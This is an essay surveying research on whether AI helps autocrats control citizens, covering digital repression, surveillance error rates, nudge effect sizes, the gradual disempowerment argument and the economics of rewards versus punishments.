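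East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees in a country of about 16 million people. In *The Digital Dictators* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright pointed out that governments don't have to pay wages to a program that reads text messages. Governments still need officials to act on what the program finds, and officials shirk. Chinese cities therefore also monitor their own frontline staff, using tools such as GPS tracking. According to the Population Studies and Training Center (2026) at Brown University, the sociologist Han Zhang used 51,611 procurement contracts to study monitoring of the public and of officials, and found that either can reduce protest on its own.

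Repression also hurts a government politically because people resent it. The argument for control through gratification relies on this, but digital surveillance may cause less resentment than informers do. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu asked more than 500 students at two Chinese universities to read about digital surveillance, surveillance by people, or neither. Reading about either kind made students less willing to protest and less confident that others would join them. Surveillance by people also clearly reduced their trust in one another and their belief that the government was legitimate, whereas digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no statistically significant effect on legitimacy. Xu explains the difference by arguing that people react to signs that another human is watching, and software gives few of these.

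This advantage may depend on people not thinking much about the software. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which reports a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, found that learning about digital control greatly reduced people's positive emotions but only slightly strengthened their negative ones. Chen and Zhan (2025) also argue in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* that people's reactions depend on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether they realise that the state means to control them.

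### Digital tools alongside older violence

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that dictatorships that increased digital repression also increased torture and political killings, although digital surveillance might be expected to reduce such violence by letting rulers control people cheaply and quietly. The paper measured digital repression since 2000 with an index that combined expert ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring, internet filtering and shutdowns. When a government's score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 per cent. The results for torture and killings were similar when the analysis left out years of civil war.

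They think digital tools help governments find the people they want to hurt. Egypt's government, for example, installed software on dissidents' phones that let it read their emails and see whom they had contacted, and reports link the attacks to at least 33 arrests. The figures can't prove that this is the general explanation. A government that feels threatened may step up monitoring and torture at the same time, and experts who think a government is becoming harsher may give it worse scores on both.

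Guriev and Treisman's finding that newer autocrats kill fewer people can still be right, because it compares different generations of rulers, while Frantz and colleagues follow the same governments from year to year. Their findings are also compatible with Xu, who expects repression to replace public benefits but does not claim that surveillance will replace prisons. They do cast doubt on the idea that AI will make coercion gentle. Frantz and colleagues also describe how the same systems can be used to grant or deny benefits. A Chinese "smart city" can provide or refuse services person by person, and someone who criticises the government online might lose the right to rent a flat without a deposit.

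It is less clear how much digital repression helps rulers survive. Dictatorships that used more of it were less likely to collapse in a given year, by about 1.3 percentage points from a baseline of 3.7 per cent. But when Frantz and colleagues looked at changes within each dictatorship, the effect was close to zero.

### False alarms

Xu's theory requires that the police can find the right people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI can't do this reliably for a whole population, because serious opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are threats, and judges 99 per cent of people correctly. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one alert in a thousand will be right. The police can raise the threshold for an alert and miss more opponents, or lower it and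 harass more innocent people, who may then become opponents.

Greater accuracy could change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can. If the system wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, it would produce about ten false alarms and half its alerts would be right. The police could also run a second check on everyone the system flagged. The better objection is that bad data would make such accuracy very hard to reach. People who know which words and routes attract attention avoid them, and local officials report whatever makes them look competent.

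The objection applies much more to predicting who will become a dissident than to tracking people the police already suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising known people. The Golden Shield's blacklist of petitioners worked this way, so Xu's results could hold even if prediction never becomes reliable.

Mistakes and abuses can still harm a ruler. During the Covid pandemic, China gave people coloured health codes that decided whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of angry bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. This repression was precise and took little effort, but it also showed the public that officials could misuse a health measure. That November, protests against the Covid rules spread across the country. The government dropped most of the rules in December but also detained some of the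 protesters.

Iran's government used AI cameras to find women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras also did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people protested and the government still relied on live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, add that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown. Dissent might have risen even more without surveillance, as they acknowledge and as the weather study suggests, so the rise doesn't show that surveillance fails. They also note that China already had neighbourhood committees and local police stations to act on what surveillance found. They expect AI to matter most to governments that never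 built such a network and can now buy parts of a surveillance system ready-made.

### When people know they are being watched

People may also use surveillance to send the government a message. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a mathematical model of a government that must decide whether to repress without knowing how bad conditions are. Citizens fear that a well-informed government will repress more. But if they have public information about conditions, they also know that a watching government will notice their complaints, which gives them a reason to protest together. Because they coordinate, the government learns less from what it sees, and on average it represses less.

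The model shows that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. An experiment in Kazakhstan gives some reason for doubt. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports that people who follow foreign media are normally more willing than others to answer survey questions, but they were the ones who declined to answer when researchers reminded them of surveillance. Both results may be right, because declining to answer a survey is very different from staying home during a protest.

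Fear of surveillance can also wear off, so a ruler can't count on cameras to keep the wider population as obedient as it was when they were new. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, published in August 2026, studied two Chinese surveillance pilots that happened to coincide with national social surveys. New surveillance made people considerably more compliant, but the effect shrank as they got used to it and revised their estimates of the risk of disobeying. Adding more surveillance did not restore the initial increase. The study covered everyday compliance by ordinary citizens, so cameras might still help the police arrest organisers after other people have got used to them.

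## The views that this is ordinary choice, or that no one is in control

Huxley and Xu both assume that someone is in control, though Huxley expected rulers to please people and Xu expects them to arrest the few who cause trouble. Other writers doubt this. Some economists and libertarians would say that a resident who takes a heating discount, watches a video feed or talks to a chatbot is making an ordinary choice, and that calling this control insults her. Some AI researchers worry instead that people could lose their influence over society without any ruler taking it from them.

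### The argument from choice

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference that goes back to a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. A resident who sorts her rubbish to save €20, when she could have ignored the city's offer, apparently prefers sorting with the discount to not sorting without it. The offer gave her an extra option, so on this reasoning it can't have made her worse off. Someone who spends the evening on a video feed could likewise have read a book or rung a friend. An outsider who says the feed controls her claims to know her interests better than she does, usually while knowing much less about her life.

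Another argument, based on respect, is that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes. Evidence that people choose badly doesn't refute it, because it doesn't depend on their choosing well.

But a choice doesn't by itself show that nobody coerced the chooser. A passer-by who hands a robber her purse also reveals a preference for losing her money over getting hurt. The defence therefore covers only genuine offers, such as the city's discount in its first winter. It also doesn't account for people who open a feed every night and wish they didn't.

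The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) that the claim that people nearly always choose what is best for them is either true by definition, and so uninteresting, or testable and false. For example, a novice playing chess against an expert makes bad moves that a few hints would improve. They think people choose better where they have experience and good information, as with ice cream, than among medical treatments or investments. Choosing a video for the evening is probably more like choosing ice cream, but hardly anyone has enough experience to judge how ten years of confiding in a chatbot would affect them.

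Their other objection is that people often have no settled preference to reveal. Patients are far more likely to agree to an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10 per cent are dead. Far more employees save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than when they have to sign up.

Sunstein and Thaler imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put first what she thinks is best for them, choose the order at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what they would have chosen on their own. The last option may be impossible, though it sounds the most respectful, because what customers choose depends partly on the order. Since she has to put the food in some order, she can't avoid influencing them. Sunstein and Thaler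 conclude that planners should steer people towards what is good for them and leave them free to refuse.

This helps the defenders of ordinary choice, because a company that arranges a feed is doing what every shop and canteen does. But it also weakens their main evidence, since people's choices partly reflect how someone else arranged the options. It doesn't make every arrangement acceptable either, because the director has to put something first but doesn't have to study each customer and rearrange the counter as he walks up. Sunstein and Thaler expect competition to restrain her, though they admit that it leaves her a lot of freedom when customers' preferences are unsettled.

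### How much nudges change behaviour

Thaler and Sunstein later defined a "nudge" as a way of presenting options that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. The city's €20 discount isn't a nudge, because it changes the price. A letter telling residents that most of their neighbours sort their rubbish would be one, and so would enrolling everyone in a recycling scheme by default. Default enrolment also counts as reward-based control, because it saves effort for people who go along with it.

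If nudges hardly affect people, it is easier to believe that people are making up their own minds. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares randomised trials in academic journals with all the comparable trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to government services. The trials measured whether people did something, such as getting a vaccine or renewing a savings plan. The sample sizes and starting rates below come from their 2020 working paper.

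| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

Small trials can reliably detect only large effects. If researchers don't publish trials that find no clear effect, the published small trials will be mostly those that found a large one, sometimes by luck. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. The academics more often dealt with people face to face, for example, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

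A single doubtful study can also shift the academic average. In one such study, telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same apparently raised the organic share from 25 to 76 per cent. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, pointed out that the researchers hadn't randomly assigned shoppers to the comparison group, and that dropping the paper cuts the average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

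An increase of 1.4 percentage points is still useful to a government. If it writes to a million people, about 14,000 more of them will do what it asks, at almost no extra cost, and the rest will do what they would have done anyway. DellaVigna and Linos excluded financial incentives and changes to default options, and changing defaults tends to have larger effects. Their figure is therefore a fair estimate for letters and reminders, but not for everything a controller might try.

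A larger dispute began in 2022, when Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and got 0.04. By their calculation, the data fitted an average of zero about as well as an average above zero, so they had no real evidence for or against an overall effect. They did find strong evidence that nudges which only give people information have an average effect of zero, but the evidence was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, though they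 too made an exception for defaults.

The Replication Index post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes what these averages mean. About 91 per cent of the original estimates are positive. The corrections produce an average near zero by assuming that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many nudges backfired and nobody published the results. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot. The post calculates that even in the two critical models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because an average of only positive effects has to be positive, and an official who sends a letter can't know in advance whether it will work in the intended direction.

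A company whose software tests thousands of versions on millions of users can find out which ones work and keep only those. For such a company, the spread of effects matters more than the average effect. The nudge trials therefore probably understate what a controller with AI could do, although they don't show by how much.

Later reviews have not settled the argument. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a study in which Hu and colleagues combined 14 earlier meta-analyses. The average effect was 0.27 before correction for publication bias, 0.29 after one correction and almost exactly zero after another. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) included incentives as well as nudges, and its average effect size fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. Rewards may therefore be little more reliable than nudges, at least for the health,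 savings and environmental behaviour in these trials.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* also reports that nudges work better when they point people towards something they already wanted, and that they work about as well when people know about them. This may be the best evidence for the ordinary-choice view, because it suggests that nudges often help people act on their own wishes. It is less reassuring about a system that can also change those wishes.

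### Losing influence without a ruler

The defenders of choice look at one decision at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many sensible decisions could add up to a society that people no longer influence. In the paper's account, governments and markets serve people partly because people can vote, strike and take their money elsewhere, but more because institutions need people to run them. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP.

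"Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, provide some evidence for this. They depend less on taxes, so they have less need to listen to their citizens, and they use their wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put many more governments in this position by replacing workers, officials and soldiers.

Nobody has to plan this. Companies that insist on human supervision may lose business to faster rivals, and governments fear falling behind each other. Individuals have a reason to use chatbots, which offer unlimited patience and affection that few people can get from other humans. As more people switch to AI, doing without it becomes harder, much as it is now hard to deal with a court without a lawyer.

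Suppose a town council lets software draft its budget because the drafts are better and arrive sooner. Residents let their AI assistants answer the public consultation, which saves them an evening. After ten years, few residents can follow the budget, and the council drops the consultation because only AI assistants reply. Nobody threatened the residents, and they accepted every change because it was convenient.

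People might be rich and well entertained while this happened. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, living standards hold up or rise, but people have less and less say over what the economy produces. This resembles Huxley's *Brave New World*, except that there are no Controllers running society. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, though virtual worlds and pleasant drugs may still be cheap.

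The process could also give a government new ways to coerce people. If machines did most of the work, the state might tax their owners and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state, which had depended on its citizens' taxes, would then have economic leverage over them. As with the heating discount, a later government could threaten to take the income away.

### Criticism and replies

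A common reply is that people who own shares in AI companies would still have money and therefore influence. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison shows that owners can lose power, but the aristocracy lost it to other people, such as factory owners and eventually voters. It is therefore better evidence that AI could move power from one group to another than that it could disempower everyone.

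Other critics expect one institution to correct another, as when the state regulates the economy. Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, calls this a shell game. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the state, the economy and culture would all need people less at the same time, and shifting a burden onto any one of them would strain it further. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that institutions may not serve people well enough now to justify the account's starting point. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions satisfy human wishes to some degree, which is easier to defend but leaves open how much people have to lose.

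In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) complains that such scenarios leave out conflict. In his reading, every feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes matters worse, and none leads people to organise against the change. He expects people to argue about what AI means, form movements and resent the loss of their freedom. This could perhaps cause an upheaval before the most advanced systems arrive.

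Jedlička is right that the scenario says little about resistance, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The timing of any resistance seems crucial. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and most successful movements in history arose among people whom somebody needed. Jedlička's objection is strong if people resist early, but much weaker if convenience keeps them content until nobody needs their labour.

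*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) considers smaller losses of control that could come sooner. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause the loss. Someone who lets an AI assistant plan her weekends may enjoy them more and still get worse at deciding what she wants to do. The definition is useful because it includes the ability to choose goals, which revealed preference ignores. But it is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been able to lose control in this sense, so showing that AI has made the problem worse would require measurements over several years.

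The forum post on preconditions also summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, which describes how the loss could reinforce itself. People hand decisions to AI because it decides faster, their own abilities then waste away, and resistance gets harder. This is plausible, but still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to check their own forecast, such as tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much popular culture humans still create.

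### Where these writers disagree

Evidence could settle some of the disagreements between Huxley, Xu, the defenders of choice and Kulveit and colleagues:

- Does a ruler with AI spend less by rewarding many people or by punishing a few?
- Do discounts, points and nudges change behaviour that matters to a ruler, or only small habits?
- Does entertainment keep people out of politics, or would they have stayed at home anyway?
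- Do people who keep using a feed or a chatbot still want to once they have thought about it?
- Will people notice that they are losing influence while governments and employers still need them?

Other disagreements are moral:

- Can an offer wrong someone who accepts it gladly, for instance by manipulating her?
- What are people entitled to keep once they depend on a state or a company for their income or their friendships?
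- Have comfortable people lost anything that matters if they can no longer affect how their society is run? Huxley and Skinner disagreed about this.
- Who has to answer for a harm that nobody planned and everybody helped to cause?

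## Whether rewards or punishments cost a ruler less

A government that rewards obedience pays each time it sees someone obey, while one that threatens punishment acts only when it sees someone disobey, so it spends nothing on punishment if the threat works on everyone. The law and economics scholars De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci build a general theory on this difference in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013). They conclude that threats suit simple rules that nearly everyone can follow, while rewards suit demands that are complicated or fall more heavily on some people than others. They don't discuss AI, so the points about AI below are inferences from their theory.

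### The price of near-universal obedience

Suppose a government wants a million residents to sort their rubbish, which takes effort that each of them values at €10 a year. Inspectors check one resident in ten. The reward for passing, or the fine for failing, has to be €100, because a one-in-ten chance of €100 is worth €10. Say that 98 per cent comply and the rest can't or won't.

If the government uses rewards, it pays €9.8 million to the 98,000 residents its inspectors find sorting their rubbish, whereas if it uses fines, it has to punish only 2,000 people.

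If cameras check every bin, the incentive can fall to €10, because residents are certain to get it. But the government now owes €10 each to 980,000 people, which again comes to €9.8 million. Better monitoring by itself spreads the same money over more people without reducing the total bill for rewards.

Whether fines are cheaper also depends on what it costs to impose one. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) derives a rule for the case in which inspectors make no mistakes. Rewards are cheaper only if rewarding everyone who complies costs less than punishing everyone who doesn't. Here there are 49 compliers for every violator, so a €100 reward would be cheaper only if each punishment cost the government more than €4,900. A fine won't cost that much, but a long prison sentence might.

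These figures include the whole reward as a cost. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci mostly assume a benevolent lawmaker, who would count only the expense of handling the payment, because the payment itself moves money from one citizen to another. A ruler who wants the money for himself would count the full payment.

By the same arithmetic, threats cost a ruler little when the act he wants to prevent is rare. This is why governments don't pay people for not stealing. In the hypothetical county with 200 radicals, a reward for not organising a protest would go almost entirely to residents who never meant to organise one.

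### One threat, used many times

A ruler can control any number of people with one punishment, as long as each of them obeys and he never has to use it. He can't reuse a reward this way, because he no longer has it once someone has earned it. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) illustrates the effect with a dictator who has a single bullet and tells each of his subjects in turn to obey or be shot. Each one obeys, so he still has the bullet when he reaches the next.

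The threat of a single penalty can also make two people work. Suppose a ruler wants €10 of work from each of two neighbours, Anna and Ben, but can impose only one penalty of €15. He announces that he will penalise Anna if she refuses, and that if she works, he will penalise Ben if Ben refuses. Anna works, because €10 is less than €15. Ben then faces the same choice and works too. The ruler has obtained €20 of work by threatening a €15 penalty that he never used. To get the same work with rewards, he would have to pay at least €20.

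The trick fails if Anna and Ben can agree to both refuse and split the penalty, since each would then lose €7.50 instead of €10. This is why the 2005 paper describes curfews as a help to the police and the right to associate as a limit on the state. The trick also fails under collective punishment. If the ruler splits the €15 between the neighbours whenever either of them refuses, refusing costs each of them less than working.

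Software that reads messages could help a ruler break up such deals before anyone acts on them. This fits Xu's finding that Chinese police detained more people after getting better surveillance. However, messaging apps also make the deals easier to strike. A ruler may soon have less need of the trick, because he can freeze a million bank accounts or block a million train tickets almost as easily as one. Acting together would protect people less against these penalties.

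### When rewards are the better tool

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci think rewards are better when a rule-maker doesn't know what to ask of each person. A government that wants good songs can't sensibly fine everyone who fails to write one. In another of their examples, a hundred people in a province of a million know something about a criminal organisation, and talking would cost each of them $1 million, including protection. The government doesn't know who they are. If it fined every resident who brought it no information, it would mostly punish people who had none. If it instead offered $1 million to anyone who brought information, it would spend at most $100 million and leave everyone else alone.

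Rewards are also better when a rule-maker has to ask much more of some people than of others. If a thousand visitors to a beach each spend $2 worth of effort on their own litter, and each gets $3 worth of enjoyment from the cleaner beach, the threat of a fine leaves them all better off. But if the best solution is for one visitor to clean all day, at a cost to him of $1,000, a threat would make him bear the whole burden, which paying him would avoid.

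A rule that burdens some people more than others can defeat its own purpose as well as being unfair. American law restricts logging near the nests of the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci cite research finding that landowners in North Carolina were more likely to cut their trees early if woodpeckers lived nearby. A subsidy for keeping the trees would have given them a reason to welcome the birds.

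The theory predicts that governments will use more rewards as people's work becomes more specialised, and it fits patents, volunteer armies and executive bonuses. But the legal scholar Brian Galle argues that governments use too many rewards because organised groups lobby for subsidies. The examples can't show which explanation is right, and the 2017 chapter acknowledges that nobody has tested most of the effects it describes.

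### What better information changes

AI could weaken the argument from ignorance. If a model could identify the hundred residents who knew about the criminals, the government could threaten only them. The argument from unequal burdens would still apply, but it matters only to a ruler who cares about fairness or fears what people will do to escape the burden.

Fewer mistakes would also favour threats over rewards where most people obey. Suppose that the inspectors who check one resident in ten misjudge 5 per cent of the people they see. They would fine 4,900 residents who sorted their rubbish and 1,900 who didn't, a total of 6,800. Under a reward scheme they would pay 93,200 people, about 14 for every fine. With perfect accuracy they would pay 98,000 people under the reward scheme or fine 2,000 under the other, a ratio of 49 to one.

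Better information lets a government fit rewards to each person. Suppose that residents value the effort of sorting at between nothing and €20, spread evenly across the population, that cameras check everyone, and that the government wants 90 per cent to comply. A flat reward would have to be €18, and paying it to nine residents in ten would cost €16.20 per head of population. If the government knew how each person valued the effort and paid those nine in ten just enough to persuade them, the payments would average €9 and cost €8.10 per head of population.

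Tailoring rewards halves their cost, but threats may still be cheaper. The threat of an €18 fine would persuade the same 90 per cent, and they would bear the €8.10 of effort themselves. Tailored rewards cost the government less only if it has to spend more than €81 punishing each person who refuses. For a flat reward, the threshold is €162.

A real government wouldn't save the full half, because its estimates would be wrong for some people. Adding €2 to every offer as a safety margin would raise the cost to €9.90 per person. People would also have a good reason to seem lazy once they found out that a keen neighbour gets €3 and a lazy one gets €17.

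### Rewards that cost almost nothing to copy

In a footnote to the 2005 paper, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest exempt from their argument rewards that a ruler can give to one person and still have for the next, such as the chance to watch a video of the last albino gorilla. Many digital rewards are like this, including films, games and a chatbot's praise. If residents valued a film subscription at €10 and each one cost the government 10 cents to supply, rewarding 980,000 people would cost €98,000 instead of €9.8 million, not counting the cost of making the films.

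This may be the strongest economic argument that AI favours rewards, but it applies only to some rewards. A faster permit is valuable because other people wait longer, so it becomes worthless when 98 per cent of residents have it. People also tire of getting more of the same thing, so a tenth film subscription would persuade hardly anyone. The government would have to withhold the films from people who disobeyed, and they might watch something else. Punishing people by freezing their accounts also costs about as little as supplying a film.

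### When the controller sees everything

Rewards and punishments differ less when monitoring is complete. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci imagine a builder who gets $100 for a job, less a $9 penalty if he finishes late. The customer could instead offer $91 with a $9 bonus for finishing on time. If the customer always checks, the builder gets $100 for being on time and $91 for being late under either contract, and only the base price differs.

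If the customer checks one job in ten, the penalty and the bonus both have to rise to $90, and the contracts come apart:

| | Base price $100, penalty $90 | Base price $91, bonus $90 |
|---|---|---|
| **On time** | $100 | $91, or $181 if the customer checks |
| **Late** | $100, or $10 if the customer checks | $91 |

On average a punctual builder still gets $100 and a late one $91. But the penalty lets a punctual builder avoid all risk, while the bonus makes his income depend partly on chance. Cautious people therefore respond more strongly to penalties than to bonuses when monitoring is patchy. Full monitoring would remove the penalty's advantage.

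A ruler who can tax can also set the base price, and so recover what it spends on rewards. Suppose the government with cameras on every bin charges each resident a new tax of €9.80 and pays €10 to each of the 980,000 who sort their rubbish. The tax covers the €9.8 million in rewards. Residents who sort end up 20 cents ahead, before counting their effort, and the others lose €9.80. The government could get the same result by fining the 20,000 violators €10 each and sharing the money among all residents. The cost of rewards is therefore a serious obstacle only for a controller that can't pass it on. By the baseline test, though, this scheme is partly a threat, because residents who don't sort lose money.

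Full monitoring most reduces the cost of benefits that people keep unless the controller catches them disobeying. The 2017 chapter compares these to wages above the market rate, which give employees a reason to avoid being fired. If inspectors check one resident in ten, the benefit has to be worth €100 and goes to everyone except the 2,000 people they catch, which costs €99.8 million. With cameras on every bin, the benefit can fall to €10 and goes to 980,000 people, which costs €9.8 million. Cheap monitoring may therefore lower the cost of benefits that a ruler can threaten to take away more than it lowers the cost of ordinary rewards.

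### An experiment with employers and employees

This arithmetic leaves out how people feel about rewards and punishments. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (2016), Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues paired students as employers and employees for at least 70 rounds. In each round, the employee chose whether to work and the employer chose whether to pay for an inspection. An employee caught shirking lost that round's wage. Some employers could also spend up to five points a round on punishing or rewarding the employee, and each point spent took three points from the employee or gave them three. Some of these employers could do this only after an inspection, and others could do it at any time.

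| Employer's extra powers | Rounds with an inspection | Rounds with shirking | Employer's points per round | Employee's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% | 22.8 | 20.1 |
| Punish after inspecting | 56% | 29% | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Reward after inspecting | 76% | 29% | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Punish at any time | 55% | 29% | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% | 33.0 | 29.5 |

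When employers had to inspect first, punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally, but punishments needed fewer inspections and employers kept the gains. When employers could act freely, those with rewards earned the most, even after paying for them. In another version, employers who could freely use both gave rewards in 71 per cent of rounds and punished in 5 per cent.

Threats seemed to work better than actual punishments. Employees who had just shirked were about as likely to shirk again whether or not the employer punished them. Employees who had worked without being inspected shirked in the next round 2 per cent of the time after a full reward and 32 per cent of the time after none.

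The version with free rewards resembles full monitoring, because employers could always tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, and an inspection only added formal proof. Other features of the experiment favored rewards. Each point was worth three times as much to the employee as it cost the employer, as with a cheap digital perk. Each employer had only one employee, so a single threat could not work on several people at once. The same two people also played together repeatedly, which gave the employer a reason to keep paying rewards and the employee a reason to expect them.

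Rewards did much worse in a related experiment, *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), which made fines and bonuses automatic instead of leaving them to the employer. Fines reduced shirking but bonuses didn't. Daniele Nosenzo attributed this to employers inspecting less often when they knew an inspection might oblige them to pay a bonus (University of Nottingham, *Big bonus equals hard work?*). A government that pays for good behaviour has the same reason to inspect less. Automatic monitoring might solve this if the government can't switch it off when money is short.

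### In the hands of a malign ruler

The choice between rewards and punishments also matters for reasons other than cost. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue that a lawmaker can use rewards only to introduce a rule, but can also use punishments to steal. A person who turns down a reward is no worse off than before, so the ruler has to offer at least as much as her effort is worth to her. If he threatens to punish her instead, he can take her effort and give her nothing in return. The multiplication effect increases this danger because it makes enforcement cheaper for good and bad rulers alike.

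The claim that "only sticks can be abused" is too strong. A ruler can tax people to pay for their own rewards, as in the rubbish example. He can also reward people for harming others. The $1 million offer that exposes a criminal gang would work just as well for finding dissidents.

Slave owners in ancient Rome mostly controlled manual workers with punishments, according to De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, but gave moderate rewards to slaves who managed workshops and the largest rewards to those who ran businesses. An owner couldn't specify how to run a business well, and he risked ruining a valuable slave by punishing an honest failure. This suggests that people have some protection from a malign ruler as long as he needs them for work he can't easily specify. If AI did that work instead, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, he would have less reason to reward them.

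### What data would settle the matter

Studies of taxpayers come closest to testing whether rewards or punishments cost a ruler less, and their results conflict. Fatas, Nosenzo and colleagues, in *A Self-Funding Reward Mechanism for Tax Compliance*, cite a field experiment in Argentina in which rewards led more people to pay their property tax. In a German trial with a local church tax, rewards had no significant effect overall, because honest people paid more and cheats paid less. In Fatas and colleagues' own laboratory experiment, fines on tax evaders funded rewards for people whom an audit found honest. This increased compliance, but only when the tax produced something of value for the group.

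A decisive study would give some districts a reward for following a rule and others a fine of the same size. Within each group, it would check one resident in ten in half the districts and every resident in the other half. It would record how many people obeyed before the scheme began, because rewards also go to people who would have complied anyway. It would then divide the government's total spending, including on appeals, mistakes and dealing with resistance, by the number of additional people who obeyed. Repeating the study with digital perks instead of money would show whether people still value the perks once nearly everyone has them. No government is likely to allow such an experiment on political obedience. The most useful records there would be budgets that list what a state spent on benefits tied to loyalty and on punishing disloyalty, before and after it automated its monitoring.

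## Whether points and perks change what citizens do

China's social credit system, the best-known attempt to steer citizens with points and perks, is a loose collection of blacklists, credit files and local point schemes that various agencies run for their own purposes. It doesn't give each person a national score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the Berlin research institute MERICS, updated in May 2022, explains that a score covering everything a person does was never planned. The government mainly wanted files showing whether companies obey the law. Among individuals, it mostly pursued people who hadn't repaid their debts.

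China's social credit system still has no national law of its own. The government published a draft for comment in November 2022, and the law firm CMS reports no further news of it. The legislature's plan for 2023 to 2028 puts the bill in the second of three priority groups, according to a translation by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. In January 2026 the site's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as not enacted. The bill is also missing from the NPC Standing Committee's annual legislative plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), which schedules 34 bills for debate and names 22 more in preparation, including one to reward good Samaritans.

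Although there is no law, ministries have kept issuing lists of rewards. The newest, from November 2026, contains more than 200 rewards for people and organisations the government considers trustworthy. Government departments can offer them faster paperwork and fewer inspections, while airlines, banks and internet companies provide easier air travel, financial services and memberships, according to 魏 (2026) in *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports 25 categories of recipient, and government departments decide who belongs in each.

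A matching list of punishments came out in March. Yicai describes it as an attempt to stop local officials from inventing their own punishments. New rules since April help people clear their records, though serious offenders can still lose access to public money and civil service jobs. So the national government is expanding rewards while keeping and standardising punishments. Many of the rewards, such as fewer inspections, matter only to businesses. The *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in March, is also about businesses.

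### How little AI is involved

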